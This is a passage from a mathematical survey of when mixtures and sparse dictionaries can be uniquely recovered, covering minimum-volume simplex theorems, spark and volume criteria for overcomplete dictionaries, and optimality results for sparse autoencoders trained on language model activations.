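2. If a vector y satisfies y·s ≥ 0 for every column s of S, and y₁ + … + yᵣ = ‖y‖, then y has at most one nonzero entry.

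The first requirement means the abundances surround the ball inside the simplex. The second excludes borderline cases such as the tie at t = 2/3, where y = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) violates it. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) connects this definition with the purity thresholds. For three or more ingredients, S is sufficiently scattered exactly when γ > 1/√(r − 1). For two ingredients, the condition is the same as having pure samples.

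The recovery theorem applies to noiseless data X = AS whose abundances are nonnegative and sum to one. If S is sufficiently scattered and X has rank r, the exact factorization with the smallest det(AᵀA) recovers the true ingredients and abundances, apart from their order. This determinant measures the squared volume of the simplex after adding the origin as an extra corner. Adding the origin doesn't change which simplex is smallest, because all the candidates lie in the same affine subspace. The invented scene has rank 2 because it has two bands, but appending a 1 to every pixel raises the rank to 3 without changing the mixtures.

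Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, credit two research groups with proving this theorem and so settling Craig's conjecture that the smallest simplex is the true one. The proof takes only a few steps. Any rival factorization has the form X = (AW⁻¹)(WS), where W is an invertible matrix:

1. The rival weights WS are nonnegative, so every row w of W satisfies w·s ≥ 0 for every column s of S. The first requirement then implies that w is no longer than the sum of its entries.
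2. By Hadamard's inequality, |det W| is at most the product of the row lengths, and therefore at most the product of the row sums.
3. The old and new weights both sum to one for every sample, so all the entries of W together sum to r. The product of r nonnegative numbers that sum to r is at most 1, so |det W| ≤ 1.
4. Replacing A with AW⁻¹ divides det(AᵀA) by (det W)². The rival is therefore at least as large as the true simplex, and the second requirement ensures that only a reordering can be equally large.

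Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos also extend the theorem to conic models, in which a sample's weights can have any total. They drop the sum-to-one constraint on each sample and instead require each row of W, which holds one ingredient's weights over all the samples, to sum to one. The same argument then works. This constraint loses no generality, because a conic model leaves the scale of each ingredient free. The determinant no longer measures the volume of a simplex around the data. However, the extended theorem suits activations better, because the codes of a sparse autoencoder have no fixed total. It also avoids the division that turns a cone into a simplex, which can amplify noise.

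Both versions require each ingredient to be absent from a varied set of samples, but neither requires an ingredient to occur alone. For each one, at least r − 1 samples must lack it, and some weighted average of those samples must be an equal mixture of all the other ingredients. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The six pixels at t = 0.6 meet it and still give the wrong triangle.

In their survey of matrix factorization, Fu and colleagues call the condition fairly mild because they find that random abundances with r − 1 zeros per ingredient satisfy it with very high probability. This can't be true for three ingredients, where two samples would lie on each edge of the triangle. Those two samples would have to fall on opposite sides of the edge's midpoint, which happens half the time at random, so all three edges would pass at most one time in eight. The condition is much easier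 to satisfy when many more samples lack each ingredient, as in sparse data.

### Counting the samples on each facet

The smallest simplex containing the data depends only on the corners of the data's convex hull. In *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, Abdolali and Gillis (2020) also use the samples between those corners. Most pixels in a real scene lack at least one material and so lie on a facet of the true simplex. Their method therefore searches for the simplex whose facets contain the most samples.

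The uniqueness theorem has two main conditions. When the data have rank r, every facet of the true simplex must contain at least r different samples, spread out enough to determine the facet. Every other facet of the data's convex hull must contain fewer samples than any true facet.

If we add three pixels to the six-pixel scene at t = 0.6, at (35, 65), (35, 35) and (20, 50), each an equal mixture of two materials, then each true edge contains three pixels. Each edge of the upside-down triangle still contains two, so counting selects the true triangle. But the smallest triangle is still the false one, because the new pixels lie on the sides of the hexagon and don't enlarge it.

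For the original six pixels at t = 0.8, comparing volumes identifies the true triangle. Counting doesn't, because both triangles have two pixels on each edge. Abdolali and Gillis accept that neither approach covers every case the other does, though they expect their conditions to hold more often in practice. Their theorem also covers some shapes with too many corners to be simplices. In one of their examples, the data form an octagon inside a square. The four sides of the octagon that lie along the square's sides contain three points each and the other four contain two, so counting recovers the square.

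Applying the rule directly means listing every facet of the data's convex hull, and the number of facets can grow exponentially with the dimension. Abdolali and Gillis therefore also give a greedy version that finds one facet at a time and counts the samples within a small tolerance of it. In tests on artificial data and real images, it handled more noise, outliers and poorly scattered data than earlier methods. It still needs a clear difference between absent and weak ingredients, because a sample with a small share of an ingredient lies just inside the facet, and noise can make it look like a sample with none.

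### Penalizing distance from the data

Javadi and Montanari's relaxed archetypal analysis uses distance instead of volume, penalizing ingredients for their distance from the data's convex hull. As the penalty's weight approaches zero, the method selects the ingredients closest to the hull among those that fit the data.

One test of the distance penalty used 250 artificial mixtures of the infrared spectra of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and trioctanoin, with at least two substances in every mixture. A standard factorization had a very small fitting error but returned inaccurate spectra. An algorithm that assumes the data include pure samples was also inaccurate. The distance penalty came closer to the true spectra than either method.

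The guarantee requires the true ingredients to be closer to the data than any other exact solution, by a margin α between 0 and 1. If a ball of radius μ fits inside the convex hull of the noiseless data, and no noise vector is longer than αμ/(30r^1.5), the error is at most proportional to the noise.

This method doesn't remove the ambiguity in the six-pixel scene. At t = 0.6, the squared distances from the hexagon sum to 720 for the true corners and 180 for the false ones, so the penalty also selects the false triangle. Another drawback of using distance for activations is that stretching one axis can change which candidate simplex is closest to the data, whereas it multiplies the volume of every candidate by the same factor.

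### Noise and sample size

The recovery theorem for the smallest simplex assumes noiseless data. With noise, the sufficiently scattered condition alone doesn't guarantee recovery, because the data may only barely satisfy it. If t is just above two thirds in the six-pixel scene, for example, the true triangle is only slightly smaller than its rival, so very little noise can make the rival the smaller of the two.

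Barbarino and colleagues prove that recovery is robust to noise when the data pass the threshold by a margin, meaning that γ is at least 1/p for some p below √(r − 1). Each sample may lie up to ε from the simplex, where ε is the length of the largest noise vector. The permitted noise is proportional to σ, the smallest singular value of A. It shrinks to zero as p approaches √(r − 1), and it shrinks quickly as the number of ingredients, r, grows, because the formula divides by r^4.5. For ten ingredients with γ = 0.5, ε can be at most about 0.000008σ times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

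The bound on the error grows with the square root of the noise, so halving the bound requires cutting the noise to a quarter. When the samples are nearly pure, Barbarino and colleagues obtain a better bound, which is the sum of a term proportional to the noise ε and a term that depends only on how far the samples are from pure. The second term remains even without noise, when the exact theorem guarantees zero error, so the bound is looser than it needs to be.

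Other work addresses how many samples an accurate estimate requires when the noise is random. In *Fundamental Limits of Learning High-dimensional Simplices in Noisy Regimes*, Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2025) study samples spread uniformly over a simplex of dimension d, with Gaussian noise added. Nearly pure samples are extremely rare under uniform sampling in high dimensions. With 21 ingredients, the probability that a given ingredient makes up at least 90% of a sample is 1 in 10²⁰.

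The smallest enclosing simplex performs badly here, because noise pushes many samples outside the true simplex. Saberi and colleagues instead consider a fine grid of candidate simplices. They blur each candidate with the same noise, and select one whose blurred distribution is close to that of the data. To reach an error of δ, measured by how much the estimated and true distributions differ, this takes about

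(d²/δ²) · e^(O(d/SNR²))

samples, where SNR is the ratio of the spread of the simplex to the spread of the noise. The exponential factor stays bounded if SNR grows at least as fast as √d. For a simplex of dimension 100, the exponent is a constant times 1 when SNR is 10, but a constant times 25 when SNR is 2. They also prove that every method needs a number of samples at least of the order of d³v/δ² + d/δ, where v is the variance of the noise.

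Their estimator takes exponential time, so the result shows how much information the samples contain but doesn't provide a practical method. In *Scalable Minimum-Volume Simplex Estimation with Non-Asymptotic Analysis*, Li, Guo and Zeng (2026) study a faster method that trains a small neural network to produce the abundances. They ran it on up to 100 million artificial samples. For a simplified version of the estimator, they prove that the number of samples needed grows roughly as d²/δ² for a fixed dimension, and that the same rate holds under bounded noise of order δ²/d. They also prove that at any fixed noise level the error can't shrink faster than 1/√n with n samples, so cutting the error to a tenth requires about 100 times as many samples.

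The proof applies only to the exact minimum of the simplified objective, and training may not reach the minimum of the full one. It also requires a minimum number of samples. For a simplex of dimension 7, the bound on that number is already about 10¹¹, a thousand times the largest number used in the experiments. Finally, the proof assumes uniform sampling, under which almost every sample contains some of every ingredient. This assumption fits activations poorly, because sparse features are absent from most tokens.

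### Finding the simplex and checking the condition

Finding the smallest enclosing simplex is NP-hard in general. The usual algorithms improve an initial guess. They often work well but can't guarantee finding the smallest simplex, so they may return a wrong answer even when the true simplex is the smallest one. Saberi and colleagues cite one polynomial-time algorithm with a proof for noiseless uniform samples, but it needs on the order of d²² samples, or about 10²² when d = 10.

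The theorems also assume that the number of ingredients, r, is known. Without noise, researchers can find r by computing the rank of X, because the recovery theorem requires the two to be equal. Noise adds some variation in every direction, so researchers have to decide how much of the total variation to count as signal.

Checking whether a known S is sufficiently scattered is also NP-hard. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) gives a method that is practical for small problems. The method searches for the longest vector x whose entries sum to one and for which x·s ≥ 0 for every column s of S. The condition holds if the greatest length is 1 and only the standard basis vectors reach it. For the six pixels at t = 0.6, the vector (−0.5, 0.75, 0.75) meets both constraints and has length 1.17, so the condition fails.

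The check took under 15 seconds for each of five real images with three to seven materials, but it became much slower as the number of ingredients grew. In artificial tests with 20 ingredients and 200 samples, it often reached the five-minute limit, so checking a dictionary with thousands of atoms this way isn't realistic.

Gillis and Luce applied the check to estimated abundances because the true ones were unknown. The estimates for Jasper Ridge, Urban and San Diego airport passed, and those for Samson and Terrain failed. A pass proves that the estimate is the unique smallest solution for the noiseless image rebuilt from it, but not that the estimated materials are the real ones.

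The six-pixel scene shows why passing the check is weak evidence. With t = 0.6, the false triangle describes every pixel as a mixture of 75% and 25%. The larger share exceeds the two-thirds limit, so the false abundances count as sufficiently scattered and pass. The same pixels could also come from a scene where the upside-down triangle is the true one, and Craig's rule would then be right. No calculation on the pixels alone can distinguish the two scenes, because the condition concerns the hidden abundances. Researchers need outside evidence, such as a measured spectrum of one material or a reliable limit on how mixed the samples are.

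### Features that are absent from many tokens

The scattered condition is far more plausible for activations than the pure-sample assumption. A token with ten active features is a poor sample of any one of them, but it is still useful because all the other features are absent. Each sparse feature is missing from most tokens, so a large text collection contains many varied combinations of other features without it.

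Some kinds of feature still violate the condition. If every activation contains a component for the token's position in the text, no token lacks that component. Features that depend on each other also violate the condition. In the golden retriever example, every token without the "dog" feature also lacks the "retriever" feature, so no average of these tokens, however many the researchers collect, can be an equal mixture of all the features except "dog".

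The requirement that the ingredients be linearly independent is a more serious obstacle. Under superposition, a layer has far more features than dimensions, so the feature vectors can't form a simplex with a volume to minimize. Volume criteria for overcomplete dictionaries therefore need different definitions and proofs. Ordinary SAEs also need separate optimality conditions, because their training has no volume term.

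## Proofs for more features than dimensions

A simplex in a layer with 768 dimensions has at most 769 corners, but an SAE trained on that layer may have 3,840 atoms. Most proofs for such large dictionaries also assume that each activation uses only a few atoms.

### Where simplex geometry stops

A square is the simplest shape with too many corners, and no point inside it has unique weights. The centre, for example, can be made from either pair of opposite corners. Suppose the corners are four ingredients, A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (1, 1) and D at (0, 1). Because the diagonals share a midpoint, adding the same amount to the weights of A and C and subtracting it from those of B and D doesn't move the point. The point (0.5, 0.25) could therefore be 50% A, 25% B and 25% C, or 25% A, 50% B and 25% D. Even someone who knows all four corners exactly can't tell whether this point contains any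 C.

An ingredient may also have no corner. In the invented scene, soil, grass and water average to (30, 50). Suppose a fourth material, gravel, has that spectrum. Every mixture that includes gravel lies inside the original triangle, so adding gravel changes neither the convex hull nor the smallest enclosing triangle. Even a pixel of pure gravel comes out as an equal mixture of the other three materials.

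Sparsity can reveal the missing material. If no pixel contains more than two materials, all the pixels lie on six line segments: the three edges of the triangle and the three segments from its corners to (30, 50). A method that looks for lines instead of corners can find gravel where the inner segments meet. In the square, limiting each mixture to two ingredients makes the weights unique everywhere except at the centre.

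### Sparsity and the spark of a dictionary

Let m be the number of dimensions, k the number of atoms, and s the largest number of atoms active in any one activation. (Here k counts atoms, not the entries that a TopK SAE keeps.) Suppose two different codes, each with at most s active atoms, reconstruct the same activation. Their difference has at most 2s nonzero entries, and the dictionary maps it to zero, so the atoms at those entries are linearly dependent.

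Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, define the spark of a matrix as the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Sparse codes for a known dictionary A are therefore unique if

s < spark(A)/2

Conversely, if a set of 2s or fewer atoms is dependent, splitting it into two halves gives two codes for the same vector.

The square shows that this limit is exact. Appending a 1 to each corner's coordinates keeps the mixtures the same and gives four vectors in three dimensions. Any three are linearly independent but all four are dependent, so the spark is 4. The condition therefore guarantees unique codes for one active atom but not for two. Uniqueness fails at the centre, which is the midpoint of both diagonals and so has two different two-atom codes.

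Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most m + 1. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the condition allows up to 384 active atoms, provided that every set of 768 atoms is independent. Random atoms meet this requirement with probability 1. Having 32 active atoms would be far below the limit. But a dictionary that contains both an atom and its exact opposite has a spark of 2, so the condition guarantees nothing. Merging the two into one atom with a signed coefficient fixes this. Near-opposite atoms leave the spark high, but the condition is then of little use for noisy data, where almost dependent atoms are nearly as harmful as dependent ones.

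The dictionary is also unknown, and Cohen and Gillis describe two early theorems that guarantee both it and the codes when the spark condition holds. The first, by Aharon and colleagues, needs at least s + 1 samples for every combination of s atoms. With 3,840 atoms, that is 22 million samples for s = 2, 38 billion for s = 3, and about 5 × 10⁸⁰ for s = 32. The second, by Hillar and Sommer, needs about 10¹⁶⁰ samples for s = 32. Aharon's theorem also assumes that samples from different combinations never line up by accident, which Cohen and Gillis consider close to assuming uniqueness from the start.

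They prove a much better result for dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, where the number of samples grows as k³/(k − s)². For k = 768 and s = 32, this is about 840, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The samples must be well spread among the subspaces that are each spanned by all but one of the atoms.

An example with nine samples shows why the spread matters. With three atoms and two active per sample, the rescaled samples lie on the three lines through pairs of atoms. Two triangles can be drawn so that their sides, extended if necessary, cross at nine points. If there is one sample at each crossing, every side of both triangles contains three samples, so the corners of either triangle are a valid dictionary. Adding one sample to any side of the true triangle makes its corners the only valid dictionary. That side then contains four samples, and three lines can cover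 four collinear samples only if one of the lines runs through all of them. Random samples almost never form the nine-point pattern, but it disproves a theorem that Georgiev and colleagues published.

### Volume criteria beyond the simplex

The combinatorial theorems need so many samples because they treat each combination of atoms separately. Volume criteria avoid this by using all the samples together. In *Polytopic Matrix Factorization*, Tatli and Erdogan (2022) extend the idea from simplices to polytopes, which are bounded shapes with flat faces, such as cubes. They assume that every code lies in a polytope chosen in advance. Among the factorizations X = AS that meet this condition, they select the one with the largest det(SSᵀ), so that the codes spread out as much as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing det(AᵀA), because any change of factorization that multiplies one determinant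 divides the other by the same factor.

Their recovery condition resembles the sufficiently scattered condition for simplices. The convex hull of the true codes must contain the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the polytope, with a restriction on where the hull and ellipsoid may touch. For sparse codes, one suitable polytope contains every vector whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most one. In three dimensions, this polytope is an octahedron and the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 0.58. An equal mixture of all three atoms lies on the ball's surface, while a pure code has length 1 and lies outside it.

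This framework gives the square a unique description. It can use two ingredients, one horizontal and one vertical, instead of mixing the four corners. Their strengths range from −1 to 1 and are measured from the centre, so the centre has strength zero in both. Tatli and Erdogan require A to have full column rank, so the ingredients can never outnumber the dimensions.

In 2023 Hu and Huang, in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, applied a volume criterion to complete dictionaries, which have exactly as many atoms as dimensions. Their rule is:

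minimize |det A|, subject to X = AS, with the absolute values in each row of S summing to at most 1

Each row of S holds one atom's coefficients across all the samples, so the constraint limits the atom's total use. Constraining rows loses no generality, as in the conic version of the simplex theorem.

The recovery condition concerns the true codes, after scaling each row so that its absolute values sum to 1. Multiplying each sample's scaled code by its own number from −1 to 1 and adding the results gives a vector, and the set Z of all such vectors lies inside the hypercube [−1, 1]ᵏ. The condition requires Z to contain the unit ball, and the surfaces of Z and the ball may touch only where the ball touches the hypercube.

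The proof closely follows the one for simplices. Let W be the matrix that turns the true codes into a rival's codes, and let w be one of its rows. Since Z contains the unit vector in the direction of w, the length of w can't exceed the absolute sum of the corresponding row of the rival's codes, which is at most 1. Hadamard's inequality then gives |det W| ≤ 1, so the rival's volume is at least as large as the true one.

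Two atoms that always occur together violate the condition. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the only samples have codes (1, 1) and (1, −1). Z is then a diamond that doesn't contain the unit disc. The rule ranks the true dictionary below one with atoms (1, 1) and (1, −1), which has half the volume and needs only one active atom per sample. Hu and Huang explain that each atom generally has to be absent from at least k − 1 samples. The same minimum number of samples applies to the smallest enclosing simplex.

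The theorem doesn't require the atoms to be nearly perpendicular, as many earlier results did. It needs only an invertible dictionary. If each coefficient is nonzero with probability p, and the nonzero values follow a normal distribution, the condition fails with probability at most

4 · exp(k log k − np(1 − p))

where n is the number of samples. For 768 atoms with an average of 32 active, this bound drops below 1 at about 128,000 samples. Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, extend the theorem to systems that change over time in response to unknown sparse inputs. Their version still can't have more atoms than dimensions.

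### A criterion for overcomplete dictionaries

Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, remove that limit. Let u₁, …, uₖ be the absolute row sums of S, so that each measures the total use of one atom. Their objective is:

minimize ½ log det(AAᵀ) + max (d₁u₁ + … + dₖuₖ), subject to X = AS

The maximum is over all weights d whose squares sum to m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it equals √m · √(u₁² + … + uₖ²), so the second term penalizes heavy use of the atoms. The first term measures the volume of the dictionary using det(AAᵀ), because the usual determinant, det(AᵀA), is always zero when there are more atoms than dimensions. det(AAᵀ) is positive as long as the atoms span the space, and it equals the sum of the squared volumes spanned by every choice of m atoms. Shorter atoms reduce the first term but require larger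 codes, which increase the second.

The recovery condition, called strong scattering, uses the same set Z as Hu and Huang's theorem but requires it to contain more than the unit ball. The larger set, B, consists of lists of cosines:

1. Choose k vectors in m dimensions that form the rows of a matrix with orthonormal columns.
2. Choose any direction p in the same space.
3. List the cosines of the angles between p and each of the k vectors, with zero for any vector of length zero.

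B contains the lists from all possible choices, and Z must contain B. Their boundaries may meet only at lists in which p points along one of the k vectors. When k = m, B is the unit sphere and the condition is the same as Hu and Huang's. With three atoms in two dimensions, B extends much further than the unit ball. It touches each face of the cube along a circle of radius 1, while the unit ball touches each face at one point.

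By the theorem, every global minimum gives the true dictionary, apart from the order, sign and scale of its atoms, if the factorization is exact, A and S each have linearly independent rows, no atom is zero and strong scattering holds.

Recovering the codes requires a separate condition, because an activation may have several codes even when the dictionary is known. Sun and Huang require every true code to have at most s active atoms. They also require that, after the atoms are suitably scaled, minimizing the sum of absolute coefficients recovers every such code. The restricted isometry property is one way to guarantee this recovery. The square fails the recovery requirement for s = 2, because the weights sum to 1 in both descriptions of its centre. Sun and Huang note that even the weakest conditions of this kind require s to be below m/2, which is 384 for a layer with 768 dimensions.

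### The sample bound and its proof

To estimate how many samples strong scattering needs, Sun and Huang assume that each sample uses s atoms chosen at random, with strengths drawn from a normal distribution. They state that the number of samples grows as

(k²/m) log(k²/m)

For m = 768 and k = 3,840, k²/m is 19,200 and its natural logarithm is 9.86, which gives about 189,000 samples before any constant. The explicit bound in the same theorem is much less encouraging. It puts the probability of failure at no more than

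4 · exp((k/2) log(k²/m) − ns²m/k³)

With 32 active atoms, this drops below 1 only at about 1.36 billion samples. The gap is a factor of k²/(2s²), or 7,200 in this case, and is constant only if s grows in proportion to k. Here s is the number of active atoms, as in the proof, although the formula in the model's definition makes s the number of inactive ones.

The billion-sample figure isn't reliable either, because strong scattering excludes almost all the codes that the bound is meant to cover. This follows from the definition in three steps:

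1. If k is larger than m, two of the k vectors can be identical, with all the others at right angles to them. When p points along the identical pair, the list of cosines is (1, 1, 0, …, 0). Reversing one of the pair gives (1, −1, 0, …, 0). Z must contain both lists.
2. The absolute values in each scaled row sum to 1. An entry of 1 is therefore possible only if the multiplier for every sample that uses the atom is 1 when its coefficient is positive and −1 when it is negative. An entry of −1 needs the opposite multipliers.
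3. The first list then requires the two atoms to have the same sign in every sample that uses both, while the second requires opposite signs. So no sample can use both.

The same argument applies to every pair of atoms, so an overcomplete dictionary can satisfy strong scattering only if each sample has at most one active atom. With 32 active atoms per sample, the condition fails for any number of samples, so the stated probability bound can't be correct. The proof contains errors consistent with this. One step requires (m/k)^(1/4) − 1 to be positive, but it is negative because m is smaller than k. The last step sets a quantity below m/k, but the bound requires it to be at least m/k.

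The theorem about the dictionary may still hold for samples with one active atom, but that case is easy because each sample is already a multiple of an atom. The theorem offers no guarantee for an SAE with 32 active atoms.

The objective may still be useful. Sun and Huang tested it on artificial data with 10 dimensions, 20 atoms, s = 5 and 200 samples. The total squared error in the recovered dictionary was about 10⁻⁸ over several runs. These data violate strong scattering, so recovery evidently doesn't require it. The theorem's proof uses only the k vectors that come from the true dictionary, so a condition limited to those vectors might be enough. That condition would need a new proof and a new sample bound.

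Other guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries exist. Sun and Huang say that earlier proofs for particular algorithms make more restrictive assumptions and need about k times as many samples as their own stated rate. Here, those earlier proofs would need about 730 million samples, ignoring constant factors.

Even a corrected theorem would leave several differences between the model and an SAE:

- **Exact factorization.** The theorem assumes X = AS with no error. SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained, and the theorem gives no bound on how far a small error could move the atoms.
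- **Symmetric codes.** The sampling model makes positive and negative strengths equally likely and uses every atom equally often. Most SAE codes are nonnegative, and real features can be common, rare or dependent on one another.
- **Global optimization.** The guarantee applies to the global minimum of an NP-hard problem. Sun and Huang's algorithm updates the dictionary and the codes in turn, and it could stop at a worse solution.
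- **A different objective.** SAE training has no volume term. The original recipe is closer to an older form of dictionary learning. Most uniqueness results for that form are local: they compare the true dictionary only with others close to it.

### How overcomplete real layers may be

These gaps matter less if real layers have only a few more features than dimensions. Recent evidence on this comes from neurons, the hidden units in a language model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Under superposition, most neurons should respond to several unrelated things.

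Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that neurons mostly don't mix unrelated jobs. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

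The essay also describes image models whose sizes differ by a factor of 300. The smaller models used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts in one neuron. This suggests that the number of features adapts to the space available, whereas under superposition a smaller model would keep the same features and pack them more tightly.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. This neuron would have two features if we counted by input but only one if we counted by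 output.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reached a similar but more qualified conclusion about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had either only one role or a main role that accounted for nearly all their effect, but some had several unrelated roles.

None of this work tests identifiability, so its connection to the theorems is an inference. If almost every neuron represents one feature, an MLP's hidden layer has about as many features as dimensions, and the relevant results are those for complete dictionaries, such as Hu and Huang's. This is also consistent with two poles having different functions, because a signed code treats them as one atom. Researchers would have little need to unmix such a layer, since its neurons would already be the dictionary.

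But even if each neuron has one main job, a feature may still depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Combinations of neurons could still represent more features than there are neurons, and counting each neuron's jobs wouldn't detect them.

The case for few features is also weaker in the residual stream, the shared vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP's hidden layer, and the neurons in every layer write to it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through this narrower space.

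The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its prediction loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, so the test kept an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer, choosing the most strongly activated. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. If these vectors are the atoms, the spark condition allows at most 2,688 to be active at once, and a single layer exceeds that. A better selection might need fewer neurons, and several neurons may contribute to one feature. But if the model writes anywhere near as many features to the residual stream as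 the test kept neurons, sparsity alone can't make their codes unique.

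## Proofs about what sparse autoencoders recover

The theorems so far choose between dictionaries by volume, by distance, or by the number of samples on a facet. SAE training uses none of these. The original recipe minimizes the average over all tokens of

‖x − b − Dz‖² + 2λ · (sum of the entries of z)

with nonnegative codes and atoms of length one, where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Most recent proofs about this objective and its relatives describe an ideal optimum, which training may not reach.

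### What every optimal dictionary must satisfy

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a condition that holds at every local optimum, whatever process generated the data. The proof lets the codes take any nonnegative values, not just those a particular encoder can produce.

An atom's relative strength on a token is its code entry divided by its average entry over all tokens, so it is 0 when the atom is off and averages 1. For a given atom d, each other atom also has a value 1 − cos θ, where θ is its angle to d. This value is 0 if the two atoms point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The condition is that the list of these values must be a weighted average of the lists of the other atoms' relative strengths on the tokens where d is off. Dorrell subtracts 1 from everything,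 so in his version the negative cosines must lie in the convex hull of the normalized codes.

The proof works by mixing a little of the other atoms' activity into d's code. This can improve the reconstruction, but keeping the code nonnegative may require shifting it upwards, which increases the penalty. The size of the shift depends on the tokens where d was off. If the list lies outside the convex hull, a plane separates the two, and the plane's direction gives a mixture that lowers the loss, so the dictionary was not optimal.

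With only two atoms, 1 − cos θ must lie within the range of the other atom's relative strength while d is off.

| How the other atom behaves | Its relative strength while d is off | Angles that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of d, and equally strong on 10% of tokens | 0 to 10 | All |
| On whenever d is off, and never below half its average | 0.5 to 10 | Those with a cosine of 0.5 or less |
| On only when d is on | Always 0 | Only the same direction as d |

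With more atoms, the whole list must pass together. Independent features with perpendicular atoms always pass, because every other atom's relative strength still averages 1 on the tokens where d is off. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", pass with perpendicular atoms if some tokens belong to no category. They pass with any angle between atoms if, for each category, the other categories together cover at most half of the tokens.

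Dorrell also proves a result for separable data, in which each feature occurs alone on some token. The result uses a ratio for each atom, its average strength divided by its strength when alone. If some token has no active features and the atoms are perpendicular, it is enough that the ratios of all atoms but one sum to at most 1, whichever atom is left out. If features are about as strong alone as with others, this sum is roughly the average number of other active features, so the result covers data with about one active feature per token. With 32 active features per token, the single-feature tokens aren't enough for this proof, but tokens with several active features enlarge the hull, so the condition may still hold.

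Dorrell's condition closely resembles one from unmixing. The smallest enclosing simplex is the true one only if, for each ingredient, some weighted average of the samples without it is an equal mixture of all the other ingredients. When the atoms are perpendicular, every number in Dorrell's list is 1, which is also an equal mixture, measured in relative strengths. Both conditions therefore require each ingredient to be absent from a varied set of samples. The scattered condition, which applies to the true weights, guarantees recovery. Every optimum meets Dorrell's condition, which applies to the learned codes, but a wrong dictionary can meet it too.

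### Why features split and absorb one another

In the earlier dog example, tokens about retrievers lie at (1, 1) and tokens about other dogs at (1, 0). The true dictionary, with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), fails the condition, because the retriever atom is never on while the dog atom is off.

The penalty favors a different dictionary over the true one. The true dictionary needs two code entries of 1 for a retriever token, a total of 2, while an atom pointing along (1, 1) reconstructs the same token with a single entry of 1.41. The dictionary with the lower penalty has one atom for retrievers and one for all other dogs. These atoms are mutually exclusive, so they meet the condition. They are also the two extreme rays that a pure-sample method would return.

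Researchers call this outcome feature absorption when the broad atom remains but stays off for some inputs in its category. In one example that Dorrell cites, an atom for words starting with S stays off for the word "short", which has its own atom. In feature splitting, narrower atoms in a larger SAE replace a broad atom from a smaller one. For instance, an atom for base64 text split into separate atoms for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII characters. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

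If a dictionary is too small to have atoms for both "dog" and "retriever", an optimal dog atom must tilt towards the retriever direction. Dorrell proves that a missing feature can stay in the reconstruction error only if it varies enough while each atom is off, and "retriever" doesn't vary at all while "dog" is off. If half of the dog tokens are about retrievers, and the offset and penalty are negligible, the best single atom points 32 degrees away from the true dog direction.

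The SAE objective would remove a general "dog" atom whether or not the network has a general "dog" feature, so the atom's absence is not evidence that the network lacks the feature.

### Why larger dictionaries keep splitting

Even independent features can split if the dictionary has spare atoms. If two perpendicular features sometimes occur together, a third atom for their combination again lowers the penalty for those tokens from 2 to 1.41. So even if the true dictionary is a local optimum among dictionaries with two atoms, it isn't the best choice when a third is available.

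Dorrell's general test is whether the reconstruction error on every token has length λ or less. If it does, adding an atom can't improve the dictionary, and a local optimum is also a global optimum. A dictionary fails the test if any token uses two different atoms. At an optimum, the error has an inner product of exactly λ with each active atom, so an error of length λ would have to point along both atoms at once, which is impossible. If the two atoms are perpendicular, the error's length is at least 1.41λ.

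With unlimited atoms, every token therefore uses at most one. The smallest dictionary that allows this has one atom for each distinct ray from the offset through a token, not counting tokens within λ of the offset, which need no atom. Activations mix many features in varying proportions, so almost every token could lie on its own ray. In that case, there is no width at which splitting stops and the atoms are the true features. Sun and Huang's strong scattering condition likewise allows only one active atom per sample.

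The same argument explains why SAEs often contain pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions. For a small penalty, the best offset is the geometric median of the data, which for a single variable is the ordinary median. If a variable takes its minimum value on more than half of the tokens, that minimum is the median, and one atom can represent all the other values. Otherwise, the data lie on both sides of the median, and the optimal SAE needs two opposite atoms. Dorrell cites a study of the language model Gemma 2 that found such pairs among atoms active on 10–50% of tokens. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative codes.

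These proofs depend on the sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE is not penalized for using two atoms instead of one, as long as it stays within its limit of k active atoms, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

### Dictionaries that leave the codes ambiguous

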